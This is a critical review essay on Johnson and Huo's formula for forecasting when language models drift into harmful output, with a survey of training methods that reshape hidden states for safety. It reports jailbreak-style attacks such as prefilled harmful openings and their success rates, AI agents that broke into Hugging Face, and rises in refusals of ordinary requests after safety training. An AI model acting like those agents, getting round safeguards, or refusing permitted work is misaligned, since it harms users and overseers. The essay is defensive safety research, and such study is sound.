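The first version of the preprint raises another doubt. Johnson and Huo also calculated the difference between A's match with D and its match with B using cosines, which ignore length. This difference was 10 to 100 times smaller than the index, so nearly all of the index comes from length.

A's length multiplies A·B and A·D equally, so it cannot affect which is larger. That depends mostly on the difference in length between B and D. Suppose that A and B have length 1 and D has length 1.03, and that the cosine is 0.951 between A and B and 0.950 between A and D. The question vector A points slightly more toward B, but A·B is 0.951 and A·D is 0.979, so the index is positive and the formula favours D.

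B and D stay the same when the question changes, so if their lengths decide the sign, "Is the Earth round?" would get the same forecast as "Is the Earth flat?" The experimenter could easily test this by keeping the phrases and rewording the question. If the output changed but the forecast didn't, that would mean the index describes the sample phrases more than the conversation.

Johnson and Huo argue that raw dot products are the right quantity because attention uses them, but attention in the tested models uses normalised vectors. They write that the lengths still vary by 2 to 6 percent across layers, which is about as large as the index.

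The vaccine question shows how much the choice of vector length can matter. For GPT-2 the index was 0.038, so A favoured D, and by the derivation the head should produce undesirable output from the start. Yet in the first version of the paper, Johnson and Huo predicted a delay of four desirable outputs and treated GPT-2's safe opening as confirmation. They had computed n* with every vector scaled to length one. Equal lengths rule out a delayed transition, so the fraction was positive only because its numerator and denominator were both negative, and the 4 is not a number of desirable outputs. GPT-2's answer did turn from safe to harmful, as they predicted, but the formula did not justify the prediction.

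Some of the successes may also have a simpler explanation. "Is the Earth flat?" contains the word "flat", and so do obvious ways of phrasing the undesirable answer. This could bring the question's average vector closer to D. Small models also tend to repeat words from their prompt, so GPT-2 may write "flat" because the question contains it. The index and the output would then agree because both depend on the question's wording, without any competition between basins.

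The formula fails with early-layer hidden states, which counts against this explanation because the identity of each word should matter most there. Johnson and Huo also got the same signs with separately written code and different sample phrases, but this would rule out shared words as the cause only if the new phrases avoided the words in the questions. Questions that contain the desirable word would be a better test.

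### The order of questions

In the paper's most striking demonstration, Johnson and Huo asked GPT-2 the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. This demonstration does not depend on the index. According to Homeland Security News Wire, every answer was acceptable in one order and undesirable in the other. In the paper's examples, the answers also changed depending on what a user had previously asked about the shape of the Earth.

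Because Johnson and Huo had effectively switched off sampling, the difference between the two orders must come from the earlier text. This is one of the few places where they changed something and compared the outputs, so it supports the causal claim that what comes earlier in a conversation can determine whether GPT-2's later answers are acceptable.

Live Science reports that the question about vaccines came last in the undesirable order. A language model generates each token from only the text before it, so the vaccine question could not have affected the answers to the other two. The undesirable answers must have started with the first question, about hurting people or self-harm, and that answer then became part of the text for the next. This fits the single-head model, in which D keeps being selected once it is in the text. It would also fit a general tendency of GPT-2 to continue in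 the same manner, whether or not the formula is right.

Three questions can be asked in six orders, and comparing only two of them shows little about how often order matters. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Johnson and Huo's explanation is that everything said earlier affects the competition for the next output. A stronger test would record a prediction for all six orders before running any of them.

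### A warning light

Johnson and Huo propose using the formula to monitor output on phones and other devices that run a language model offline, where filters on a company's servers cannot check it. Doctors, lawyers and soldiers may have good reasons to work offline, and so may a teenager who wants privacy.

The monitor would require very little computation. A developer computes B and D in advance for each subject of concern and stores them on the device. As the model writes, the program keeps a running weighted sum of the conversation's vectors and takes its dot product with the stored ones. In the smallest GPT-2, two dot products require about 1,500 multiplications. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or about 124 million, some 80,000 times as many.

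Deciding what to look for takes the most work. Somebody has to write sample phrases for medical advice, self-harm, financial advice and so on, and adapt them to different languages and laws. Johnson and Huo describe this as a one-time job and contrast their method with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, which need new training for each subject and model. The advantage seems smaller, because their method also needs new phrases for each subject, and the developer has to run them through each model again, since hidden states from one model can't be used in another. A probe trained on the same dozen phrases would be a natural comparison.

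Johnson sees another advantage in the formula, which is meant to show the direction a model is heading as well as its distance from dangerous territory. He told Nautilus that companies have at best measured the distance, and he compared this to driving along a coastal cliff, where being close to the edge is safe as long as the car drives parallel to it. But the index in the first preprint compares one average vector with two others, so it is closer to a measure of position. Only n* describes how the conversation will develop, and testing it properly requires delayed transitions, which can have occurred in at most five of the 18 cases.

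Johnson told Live Science that the formula had worked as an early warning system when he and Huo embedded it in open models in the lab. A test for practical use would have to include many ordinary conversations, because people will switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand turns harmful, and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of both harmful and harmless conversations, only about one alarm in 110 would be real. The question about the capital of France is a start, but it is a very easy test because the sample phrases for its two basins mean nearly the same thing.

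The high share of immediate shifts also limits how a monitor could help. When the first answer is already undesirable, a warning has to come from the prompt alone. The formula can provide one because A is available before the model writes anything, but so can an ordinary classifier applied to the question. The formula would be most useful for conversations that begin well and become undesirable later, but these cases have the least evidence.

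### Old models and safety training

Xing agreed in Live Science that unmonitored offline devices deserve concern. But he objected that Johnson and Huo had tested only old, basic models without safety training, rather than the assistants people use. Johnson pointed to the shared architecture and replied that the study included fairly large models, with billions of parameters.

The reply about size is fair for Pythia-12B, but the other six models all have fewer than half a billion weights, so the result for large models rests on three cases. The objection depends more on how the models were trained than on their size. GPT-2, Pythia and OPT learned to continue text. Their developers released them without the further training that teaches a chatbot to refuse or correct a false premise, so no safeguard has failed when one of them continues "Is the Earth flat?" with nonsense.

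Researchers could still apply the formula after safety training, because they could measure A, B and D in a trained model just as well, but its forecasts might no longer be right. Several current open models are available in versions from before and after this training, and running the same questions through both would address Xing's objection directly. The case for the formula would be much stronger if the trained version gave acceptable answers and the dot products changed accordingly. If the answers improved while the index stayed positive, the formula would have failed to capture the most important change developers make.

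Johnson told Nautilus that the paper's reviewers had raised a similar point, saying he could make claims only about small models on phones. He responded by pointing to the recent incident in which AI agents from a company with extensive safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident shows that advanced systems can do things their developers don't want. But without measurements of those agents' hidden states, it can't show that the competition in the formula was the cause. The same applies to the studies of commercial chatbots that Johnson and Huo cite in support.

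### From forecasting to control

If a larger test with a fair baseline and separate labels confirmed the formula, a developer could use it to decide when to intervene, using little compute. The program could stop the answer, pass the question to a better model or add a reminder to the conversation. All of these use the forecast as a trigger without changing the geometry.

Even a perfect forecast would not show that moving B and D apart changes what the model writes. These vectors are averages that an experimenter computes from a dozen sample phrases. The model doesn't store them, so a developer would have to change the weights or the hidden states instead, and the averages could then move without the text changing. For example, shortening every hidden state that leans toward D by 4 percent might make the index negative. But the model's normalisation steps would remove most of the difference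 before the next layer used those states, so the model would probably still choose almost the same tokens.

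## Where in the network the shift takes shape

Johnson and Huo tested their formula on hidden states from the penultimate layer. A developer who wants to change the geometry also needs to know what happens earlier in the network, especially whether the competition between B and D already exists in the token embeddings, the vectors that "embedding geometry" most naturally refers to.

### Layer by layer in Pythia-12B

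In May 2026 Johnson and Huo followed the competition through all 36 layers of Pythia-12B. They used a text about the flat Earth with 65 tokens: 5 from the neutral prompt, 31 desirable and 29 undesirable. At the input and after each layer, they averaged the 65 hidden states into one vector, C, and computed

x = C·(D − B)

Here C stands for the whole conversation, whereas in ACCA it stands for added content. B and D are the averages of the sample phrases at the same layer. If x is positive, the conversation matches D better than B.

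In the first layers x was slightly negative, so the text leaned very weakly toward the desirable side. By the last layer x had reached 405 times its early size, compared with 25 times for a harmless factual question used as a control. Johnson and Huo conclude from this that the shift is not present in the embeddings.

Part of this growth probably has nothing to do with meaning. Because x is a dot product, it depends on length as well as direction, and hidden states tend to get longer with depth. If C and D − B both became five times as long, x would grow 25-fold without any change in direction, which is as much as the control grew. If lengths grew equally in both cases, the flat-Earth text would have grown by a further factor of about 16, which a change in the cosine between C and D − B from −0.01 to 0.16 would explain. In their July 2026 paper, Huo and Johnson also distinguish the contributions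 of the separation of the basins, the angle, and the growth in length.

The figure of 405 is also sensitive to small changes in the starting value of x, which is close to zero. If x had started at −0.1 instead of −0.01, its increase in size to 4.05 would have been only 41-fold. I therefore give more weight to the absence of any lean toward D in the first layers than to the size of the ratio.

The text in this measurement already contained 29 undesirable tokens, so C describes a conversation that has shifted. The result shows the depth at which Pythia-12B represents a shift in text it has read, which is useful for detecting a shift but does not forecast one. Johnson and Huo did not alter any layer to see whether the output would change.

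### Are token embeddings the right thing to change?

An average of token embeddings carries so little information about a shift because averaging ignores word order. "The Earth is flat, not round" and "The Earth is round, not flat" consist of the same tokens, so their average token embeddings are identical whatever the embedding table contains. Adding position vectors, as GPT-2 does, leaves the averages identical because both sentences fill the same positions. The averages can differ only after attention has combined "not" with the word it negates.

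This fits the February 2026 finding by Johnson and Huo that the formula gives incorrect predictions with first-layer vectors. They took this as confirmation that the formula depends on semantic structure the model has learned. But a model learns its token embeddings too, so it would be more precise to say the formula depends on what the layers compute from them.

These results weaken Johnson and Huo's April 2025 proposal to manipulate embedding geometry in real time, if "embedding geometry" means token embeddings. Those are the only vectors to change in their single-head model. But when they later measured a complete model, they found no lean toward D in its token embeddings, so there is no obvious way to choose a correction there. The proposal makes more sense if "embedding geometry" means hidden states. Testing that version requires changing hidden states during generation.

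Although x is largest in the last layers, they are not necessarily the best place to intervene. A small change in an early layer might grow along with x, or later layers might cancel it. Measurements on an undisturbed model cannot show which would happen.

In a July 2026 experiment, Huo and Johnson restricted attention in GPT-2 one layer at a time. Across 360 prompts, the model's attention became concentrated on fewer tokens with depth, except in the last layer. The restriction disrupted the text most in layers with widely spread attention, which were therefore mostly the earlier ones. This suggests that a change may have the most effect at a different depth from the one where a lean is easiest to read. The finding concerns repetition and could differ for harmful content.

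### What more layers do to the formula

The same paper extends the formula from one layer to many. The simplified model has one attention head per layer, no normalisation and no MLP, and its learned matrices have no effect. Each layer adds a weighted average of the vectors so far to the old vector. However many layers there are, the hidden state at the last position remains a mixture of A and B until the first D appears. If s is the prompt's share of that mixture, the state points along

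s A + (1 − s) B

B and D tie when the dot product of this mixture with D − B is zero. Solving for s gives

s = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

For the vectors in the earlier worked example, where the single head produced three B's, the threshold is 0.0377 / 0.1806, or 20.9%. This is the same as the single head's threshold because the equation does not include the number of layers. Depth affects only how quickly the prompt's share falls. When the simplified model uses these vectors and has one layer that adds to the old vector, the prompt's share after the first B is 20.6%, just below the threshold, so the next output is D. With two layers, the share is 31.7%, and the model produces another B.

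This delay happens because each layer lets the last position take up more content from the prompt. The size of the delay depends on how the lengths of the hidden-state vectors change across layers. Without normalisation, the vectors grow until each position attends mostly to itself. Huo and Johnson found that about five layers then determine the transition, even in a model with 20. When they rescaled the vectors so that attention stayed evenly spread, the delay grew without limit as they added layers. They argue that trained models such as GPT-2 resemble the first case, because their learned weights concentrate attention despite normalisation. A developer therefore can't predict from the number of layers alone whether a deep model will shift later than a shallow one.

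In August 2025 Johnson and Huo had described the layers as amplifying the transition. The apparent conflict with a delay disappears if amplification means that x grows in magnitude, because the timing depends only on when x changes sign.

Huo and Johnson also removed the MLPs from the real GPT-2, and then the normalisation as well. The output still ended in repetition each time, although the words changed. They conclude that attention alone is sufficient for a transition, which seems right for the shift into repetition that they tested. But removing parts from a trained model damages it badly, and a damaged model can repeat itself for many reasons. They also did not test a change from a true statement to a false one.

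### Fifty slightly disturbed copies

The 50-run simulation adds the parts missing from the toy model to form one complete transformer layer, and every run produced D. The description "random weights" makes this result sound more general than it is.

Johnson and Huo repeated each toy vector ten times, once for each head. Each head's matrices started as selectors that pass one copy through unchanged, plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.009. This noise was the only difference between runs in this part of the layer. The MLP's weights were entirely random but small. A rough calculation from their stated size suggests that the MLP contributed less than 1% of the length of the hidden state.

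So the 50 runs used slightly perturbed copies of the simple attention head, with normalisation added. They are weak evidence about the MLP because it had almost no influence. They are even weaker evidence about training, which moves the weights much further from these selectors and in directions that serve a purpose.

Johnson and Huo also started from vectors that already produce a delayed transition in the bare head. This leaves open how often training produces such vectors, which matters more for deciding whether an intervention is worth building.

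### How a smooth change in scores gives an abrupt change in text

In the worked example, the single head writes three B's and then D. Its scores change much more gradually than its text:

| Output so far | B's lead over D | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.143 | B |
| B | 0.037 | B |
| B, B | 0.009 | B |
| B, B, B | −0.004 | D |

These are the differences between the actual scores, after softmax has divided the attention weights by their total. The last change, from 0.009 to −0.004, is the smallest of the three but the only one that changes the output. Under greedy decoding, the size of the lead doesn't affect the output, so a reader can't tell from the text that the lead is shrinking.

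Sampling makes the switch more gradual. If only B and D are available and D leads by x, the probability of D is

1 / (1 + exp(−x/T))

As x rises from −0.1 to 0.1, this probability rises only from 48% to 52% at T = 1 but from almost 0% to almost 100% at T = 0.01, although the underlying scores change by the same amount in both cases.

The change becomes more visible once the chosen token is in the text and influences what follows. A single word can also settle the meaning of a sentence. After "The Earth is", the model might give "not" and "flat" nearly equal probability, but a reader sees either the start of a denial or a false claim.

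In principle, this helps anyone who wants to detect a transition early, since the lead can shrink before the text changes. But the monitor must measure the right quantity, and precisely enough to distinguish a lead of 0.009 from zero in the worked example. In Huo and Johnson's theory, x uses the hidden state at the last position, and its sign determines the greedy choice exactly. The averages they use for real models only approximate the competition between meanings, and their sign can differ from that of the gap between the two leading token scores.

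### What temperature changes

Temperature acts after the model has computed its scores, so varying it helps show how much a change at the very end can affect later text. In a May 2026 paper, Johnson and Huo ran Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on a flat-Earth prompt at temperatures from 0.01 to 1.1. They sorted the answers by how their sentences repeated, from a single repeated sentence, through cycles and irregular switching, to hardly any repetition.

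*Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (Johnson, Huo and Li, 2026), a larger follow-up, covered 12,000 continuations from 11 models. Most continuations were repetitive at low temperatures and varied at high ones. Every model passed the halfway point at a temperature between 0.425 and 0.562, and at T = 1 an average of 93% of texts were varied. The details depended on the model and the prompt. For one prompt, repetition of a single pattern remained the most common result in Llama-3.1-70B up to a temperature of 0.8.

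Johnson and colleagues emphasise that entropy, a measure of disorder, first rises with temperature and then falls. But their entropy measures only how evenly the texts divide into a repetitive group and a varied group. It is highest when the split is even, so it must peak whenever the texts go from mostly repetitive to mostly varied. The later fall does not mean that individual texts become more orderly.

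The sweeps show that temperature affects whether a model gets stuck by changing the tokens fed back into the text. They provide little information on harm because the method groups sentences by similar strings of characters. An answer that endlessly repeats "The Earth is round" is therefore in the same class as one that endlessly repeats "The Earth is flat".

In Llama-3.1-70B, Johnson and colleagues also looked for a sign of repetition in the hidden states. They defined a direction as the difference between the average states of the most and least repetitive quarters of their training runs. In 140 separate test runs, the average position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of repetition, which fell to 0.57 after they removed the differences between temperatures. They normalised the hidden states first, so growing vector lengths are unlikely to explain the result.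 However, they averaged over the same run whose repetition they were trying to predict, so the correlation is better evidence for detection than for forecasting. Pushing the hidden states along this direction also changed the amount of repetition, so the direction appears to be more than a by-product of the text.

### Abrupt changes with a frozen embedding table

If an abrupt change required the token embeddings to move, freezing them should prevent it. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, but for abrupt changes between training steps rather than within an answer. They fine-tuned (further trained) small, already trained models on ten hand-picked sentence openings, each with a correct next word and a near-synonym as its competitor. After "She watched thirty years of hard work reduced to", the correct word was "ashes" and the competitor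 was "rubble".

After every training step, they calculated a score that combines the model's probabilities with the cosines between token embeddings:

Φ = sum over words i of pᵢ (Gᵢg² − Gᵢc²)

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i, Gᵢg is the cosine between its embedding and that of the correct word g, and Gᵢc is the same for the competitor c. Φ is positive when the probability lies mostly on words closer to g than to c. In SmolLM-360M, a model with 360 million weights, Φ jumped abruptly for nine of the ten openings when all the weights were trained. For "longing" against "yearning", it hardly moved for several steps and then rose by 0.69 in a single step.

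Over 50 steps, the cosine between the competing words' embeddings changed by less than 0.0002, so the embeddings had not suddenly separated. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni then repeated the training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights, including the embedding table, and trains small additional matrices. In this case, the matrices were inside the attention heads.

| Model | Abrupt jumps with all weights trained | Abrupt jumps with LoRA |
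|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-2-medium | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Jumps also occurred for several openings in Pythia-70M with a frozen embedding table, so they persisted in some models and disappeared in others. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni have no explanation for the Llama result. The jumps that persisted show that the token embeddings do not have to move. Where jumps disappeared, the frozen table may not be the cause, because LoRA also leaves the MLPs untrained. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni estimate that it also widens the score gap in SmolLM-360M about 35 times more slowly at the same learning rate. Training everything except the embedding table would be a cleaner comparison.

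Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the abruptness to the softmax readout, which they say converts a smoothly growing score gap into a sudden change in probability. Softmax can make a change steeper, but their main example does not show this. They report that the score gap for "longing" changed by only 0.009 in the step in which its probability rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95. That rise multiplies the odds by 19, so the word's score must have increased by about 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19) relative to the rest of the vocabulary. As they acknowledge, the reported gap uses embeddings scaled to length one, so it is not the gap that softmax receives. The real scores may have jumped too, and so may the hidden states, which LoRA leaves free to change while it freezes the embedding table.

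The experiment therefore shows that the shift can occur without the embedding table moving, but it does not show that softmax is the only cause. Its relevance to chatbots is also indirect, because the models had at most about a billion weights and were trained and tested on the same ten openings.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's derivation does give the table a role that requires no movement. SmolLM-360M uses the same table for input and output, and the part that matters here is its use as output embeddings. Suppose that these vectors have length one. If a training step moves the hidden state a small distance toward the correct word's vector, that word's score rises by the full distance, and the competitor's rises by the distance times the cosine between the two. The lead therefore grows in proportion to

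1 − cosine

This is 0.15 for "longing" and "yearning" and 0.70 for a pair with a cosine of 0.30, so the closer pair needs nearly five times as many steps to gain the same lead. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni suggest separating close pairs by adding a penalty when a model is first trained, which might make later training easier, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

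## Experiments with training that changes the geometry in advance

Language models normally learn by reducing a loss that is high when they give the correct next token a low probability. This training moves the model's vectors only as far as doing so helps to predict text. Researchers can add a term to the loss that depends on the vectors themselves, such as a penalty when two vectors point the same way. Experiments with such terms come closest to the training half of Johnson and Huo's proposal, although the researchers were working on other problems.

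### Crowded embeddings

The early work aimed to improve the quality of generated text rather than to prevent harmful output. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that the word embeddings of a translation model lay in a narrow cone, with a positive cosine similarity between almost any two words. The model used these vectors as both token embeddings and output embeddings.

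In Gao and colleagues' explanation, each training step pulls the output embedding of the correct word toward the current hidden state and pushes the embeddings of all other words away from it. Rare words are almost never correct, so training pushes their embeddings together away from nearly every hidden state. For a word that never appears, they proved that the loss keeps falling as its embedding moves further in any direction that has a negative dot product with every hidden state. If the hidden states are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), for example, (−1, 0) is such a direction. They argue that the normalisation before the output makes such a direction almost certain to exist in practice.

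As a remedy they added the average cosine between different words to the loss:

loss = text loss + (γ / N²) × sum of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

Here wᵢ is the embedding of word i, N is the number of words and γ, which Gao and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. In a plot, the embeddings trained with the penalty spread out around the origin instead of lying in a cone. Performance also improved slightly. The perplexity of a recurrent network, an older design without attention layers, fell from 65.8 to 64.1 on Wikipedia articles. (A perplexity of 64 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words.) For translation from English to German, a score that measures overlap with human translations rose from 27.3 to 28.4. So the penalty did not visibly reduce ordinary ability, but Gao and colleagues did not test for harmful output.

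The penalty would be a poor tool for separating one desirable word from one undesirable word. The sum of all the cosines equals the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors, minus the number of vectors, so it is lowest whenever the unit vectors cancel out. If half the vocabulary pointed one way and the other half the opposite way, the penalty would be at its minimum even though each half was as crowded as possible. A vocabulary of 30,000 words also has about 450 million pairs, so the angle between "round" and "flat" barely affects the total. The penalty on close pairs that Prakash and Dontabhaktuni suggest would avoid averaging over all pairs.

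Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that under certain conditions the embeddings are likely to crowd together despite the penalty. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training is enough to reduce the crowding, and warns that a penalty on all embeddings can disturb frequent words whose relationships the model has already learned well. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, instead controlled how evenly the output embedding table as a whole extends in different directions.

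### Spreading hidden states to reduce repetition

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, applied the same idea to hidden states. In GPT-2's last layer, the hidden states of tokens in the same sentence had cosines above 0.95 with each other. Su and colleagues argued that this crowding is an underlying reason why models repeat themselves. Their method, SimCTG, adds a term for every pair of tokens in a training text and averages over the pairs:

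max(0, ρ − 1 + cos(hᵢ, hⱼ))

hᵢ and hⱼ are the last-layer hidden states of two tokens, and ρ sets how far apart they should be. With ρ = 0.5, which worked best, a pair adds nothing to the loss once its cosine is below 0.5.

The smallest GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia for 40,000 steps with and without this term. The term clearly reduced the average cosine in the last layer but barely changed it in the middle layers. Each model then generated 128-token continuations of 32-token openings. The table gives the percentage of four-token sequences in the continuations that were duplicates.

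| Training | Greedy decoding | Contrastive search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss only | 62.1% | 32.4% | 24.3 |
| SimCTG | 60.2% | 0.3% | 23.8 |
| Unlikelihood training | 8.0% | 1.4% | 28.6 |

The greedy column best isolates the effect of the geometry, and it shows almost none. SimCTG spread the vectors out, but GPT-2 still repeated itself nearly as much as before. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, reduced repetition far more under greedy decoding but made the model worse at predicting text.

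The large gain came from combining SimCTG with contrastive search, a rule for picking tokens that Su and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It gives each of the likeliest candidates the score

0.4 × probability − 0.6 × highest cosine with any earlier token

When a model's hidden states are crowded together, this penalty hardly distinguishes between candidates. If all cosines lie between 0.95 and 1, the penalty lies between 0.57 and 0.60, and a candidate whose probability is 0.075 higher than its rival's always scores higher. Once training has spread the hidden states out, a repetitive candidate can receive a much larger penalty than a non-repetitive one. The duplicates then fell to 0.3%, the same as in human-written text. So the training changed the output mainly by making the penalty effective during generation.

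### Most models were not crowded

Later in 2022, two members of the same team found that the problem was much rarer than they had thought. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) measured 38 models in 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion weights. The average cosine was 0.90 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.75 in the next size up, but only 0.30 in GPT-2-large and below 0.5 in every other model.

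Adding the SimCTG term when training GPT-2-large made no difference. With contrastive search, the models trained with and without it both scored about 92% on a measure of diversity, and people preferred each about equally often.

Their data are also evidence against crowding as the general cause of repetition. Without any extra training, GPT-2-large's hidden states were well spread out, yet it scored only 5.4% for diversity with greedy decoding, compared with 92.5% with contrastive search. A model can therefore get stuck in loops even when its vectors aren't crowded. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) instead attributes the loops to repetition in the training text. Dropping attention to repeated passages during training reduced them considerably, though it may make the model worse at predicting text. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022)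 trains the model to score wanted tokens above unwanted ones instead of spreading out the vectors, and this is a more direct way to change the greedy choice.

The two crowded models are the only GPT-2 sizes small enough to be among the six models tested in Johnson and Huo's preprint. When all cosines are close to one, the longer vector usually has the larger dot product, which may be one reason why nearly all of their index came from length. It cannot be the whole reason, because the OPT models of similar size were not crowded in the last layer.

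### Rerouting harmful hidden states

Unlike the work on repetition, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) targets harmful text directly. Its method, representation rerouting, turns the hidden states that accompany harmful text away from their original direction. The name "circuit breaker" comes from the idea that the model should become unable to continue coherently once it starts to write something harmful.

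The method needs two copies of a model, one frozen and one trainable. Both read the same texts, and the training compares their hidden states. Write h for the frozen model's hidden state and h′ for the trainable one's. The loss is then

c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + c₂ × ‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text

The harmful term reaches zero when the new state is at right angles to the old one. The ordinary term keeps the other states where they were. At the start of training c₁ has all the weight, and by the end the two coefficients are equal. Zou and colleagues trained only a set of LoRA matrices, and in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, they applied the loss at layers 10 and 20.

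If the training text begins with a harmful request, a model that already refuses such requests will not reach the relevant hidden states. Zou and colleagues therefore removed many of the requests, leaving only the harmful answers. They also added examples of proper refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep refusing.

| | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
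|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Complied after a harmful opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Refused ordinary requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Conversation test (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Average on knowledge and reasoning | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

This is good causal evidence that changing hidden states changes output. The loss on harmful text depends only on an angle between vectors and includes no preferred answer, so the reduction in harmful answers must come from the change in the hidden states.

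The test in the second row is the closest to an output transition. The experimenters wrote the beginning of a harmful answer into the model's own reply and let it continue, as if a transition had just occurred. In the single-head formula, the model keeps selecting D from that point on. The original Llama model behaved much like that, continuing the harmful answer 85% of the time, compared with 3% for the rerouted model. Training in advance can therefore stop a model from continuing harmful text it has started. But rerouted models often produce nonsense at that point, so the method interrupts the answer without returning it to B.

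Zou and colleagues also looked at the hidden states while Llama processed a harmful opening. Before the model had generated any tokens, the direction of these states already differed sharply from that in the original model from layer 10 onward. The vectors often became much longer too, although the loss did not reward greater length.

Zou and colleagues emphasise that benchmark scores fell by less than 1%, but Llama also refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests after the training. When they trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the protection depended on how similar the two were. They restricted their claims to single-turn conversations, which leaves open whether the effect lasts through a long exchange.

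A simpler method that left the geometry unchanged reduced harmful answers almost as much. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the same texts to detect harm from the original model's hidden states and stop the answer. They set it to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did. Averaged over five test settings, Llama gave harmful answers 32.6% of the time without protection, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with rerouting. For Mistral, the figures were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the classifier.

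### Separating harmful from benign states

Rerouting moves harmful hidden states away from their old positions, but its loss doesn't specify where they should go. This can matter, as in the earlier worked example, where A was (0.383, −0.321), B was (0.820, 0) and D was (0.866, 0.500). In two dimensions, only two vectors of the same length as the old D are at right angles to it, and the rerouting loss is zero for both. If the new D is (−0.5, 0.866), it always scores lower than B. If it is (0.5, −0.866), it scores 0.47 with the prompt against 0.31 for B, so the head selects it immediately. This second outcome should be much less common in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions, because most directions at right angles to the old one are also nearly at right angles to B and the prompt.

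Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, designed a loss that specifies the destination. They wanted the trained model to have four properties:

- benign hidden states stay close to their old positions;
- harmful hidden states move away from theirs;
- benign and harmful states are far from each other;
- harmful states are close together, so that the model gives uniform replies such as refusals instead of detailed answers.

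They conclude that rerouting has only the first two. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes a related method, RepBend, that pulls a model's hidden states toward safe ones and pushes them away from unsafe ones, measured by straight-line distance. Simko and colleagues say that RepBend gathers the harmful states together but does not explicitly separate them from the benign ones. They add that it is hard to train, because a loss that rewards distance can decrease without limit as the vectors move apart.

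Their own loss compares two distances instead of rewarding one. For a harmful text, let h be the old hidden state, h′ the new one and m the average of the new harmful states in the current batch. The harmful term is

max(0, d(h′, m) − d(h′, h) + margin)

where d is a distance that the experimenter chooses. Suppose the margin is 0.5. At the start of training h′ equals h, so the second distance is zero and the loss is at least 0.5. Once h′ is 0.2 from the average and 0.9 from its old position, the sum is −0.2, the loss is zero and training stops pushing. For a benign text with old state b and new state b′, the term is

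max(0, d(b, b′) − d(b′, m) + margin)

which keeps b′ near its old position and away from the harmful average. A further term penalises changes to the token probabilities on benign text, so this method, unlike pure rerouting, also protects the output directly.

The second innovation is a different way to expose the harmful hidden states that refusals hide. Simko and colleagues insert a small network between two randomly chosen neighbouring layers and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. The states it creates resemble benign ones, so they are hard examples for the main model to learn from. The researchers retrain the small network as the main model improves.

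They applied the method to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples. The training and experiments took about 2,000 GPU hours in total. They report that on the Llama model, the success rate fell from 29% to 5% for attacks on the input vectors and from 14% to zero for a strong attack through text, without a loss of general ability. This kind of training makes deliberate attacks harder but doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who adapt to it.

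This is the most direct test so far of whether separating B from D by training makes harmful output less likely, and the result is encouraging. But the headline figures combine the effects of the new loss and the hard examples, so they do not isolate the effect of separation. They also measure the success rate of attacks, and a defence that works well against optimised attacks could still miss slow drift in an ordinary conversation.

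### Harmless requests close to harmful ones

Some harmless requests look like harmful ones. A programmer may ask how to kill a process, or a novelist how a character would poison someone. If training pushes away everything near the harmful region, the model starts refusing these requests too, as the rise in refusals after rerouting suggests.

*X-Boundary* (2025) trains the model to keep harmless requests that lie close to the boundary apart from harmful ones. Without this step, the model mistook some of these harmless hidden states for harmful ones. The full method had the lowest rate of unnecessary refusals among the methods compared and gave strong protection against attacks spread over several turns. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers reduced Mistral-7B's coding ability by 7%, while the separation method left it intact. The multi-turn tests provide some evidence that the effect can last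 beyond one answer.

Two more recent papers train models to separate their representations of harmful and wrongly refused requests, but at different layers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies its loss at layer 13 of two Qwen2.5 models and at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, roughly the middle of that model. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the final layer, on the grounds that its hidden state directly governs which token comes next. The rerouting experiments used layers 10 and 20, so developers have no settled answer on where to change the geometry.

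### Fine-tuning that moves a model toward undesirable output

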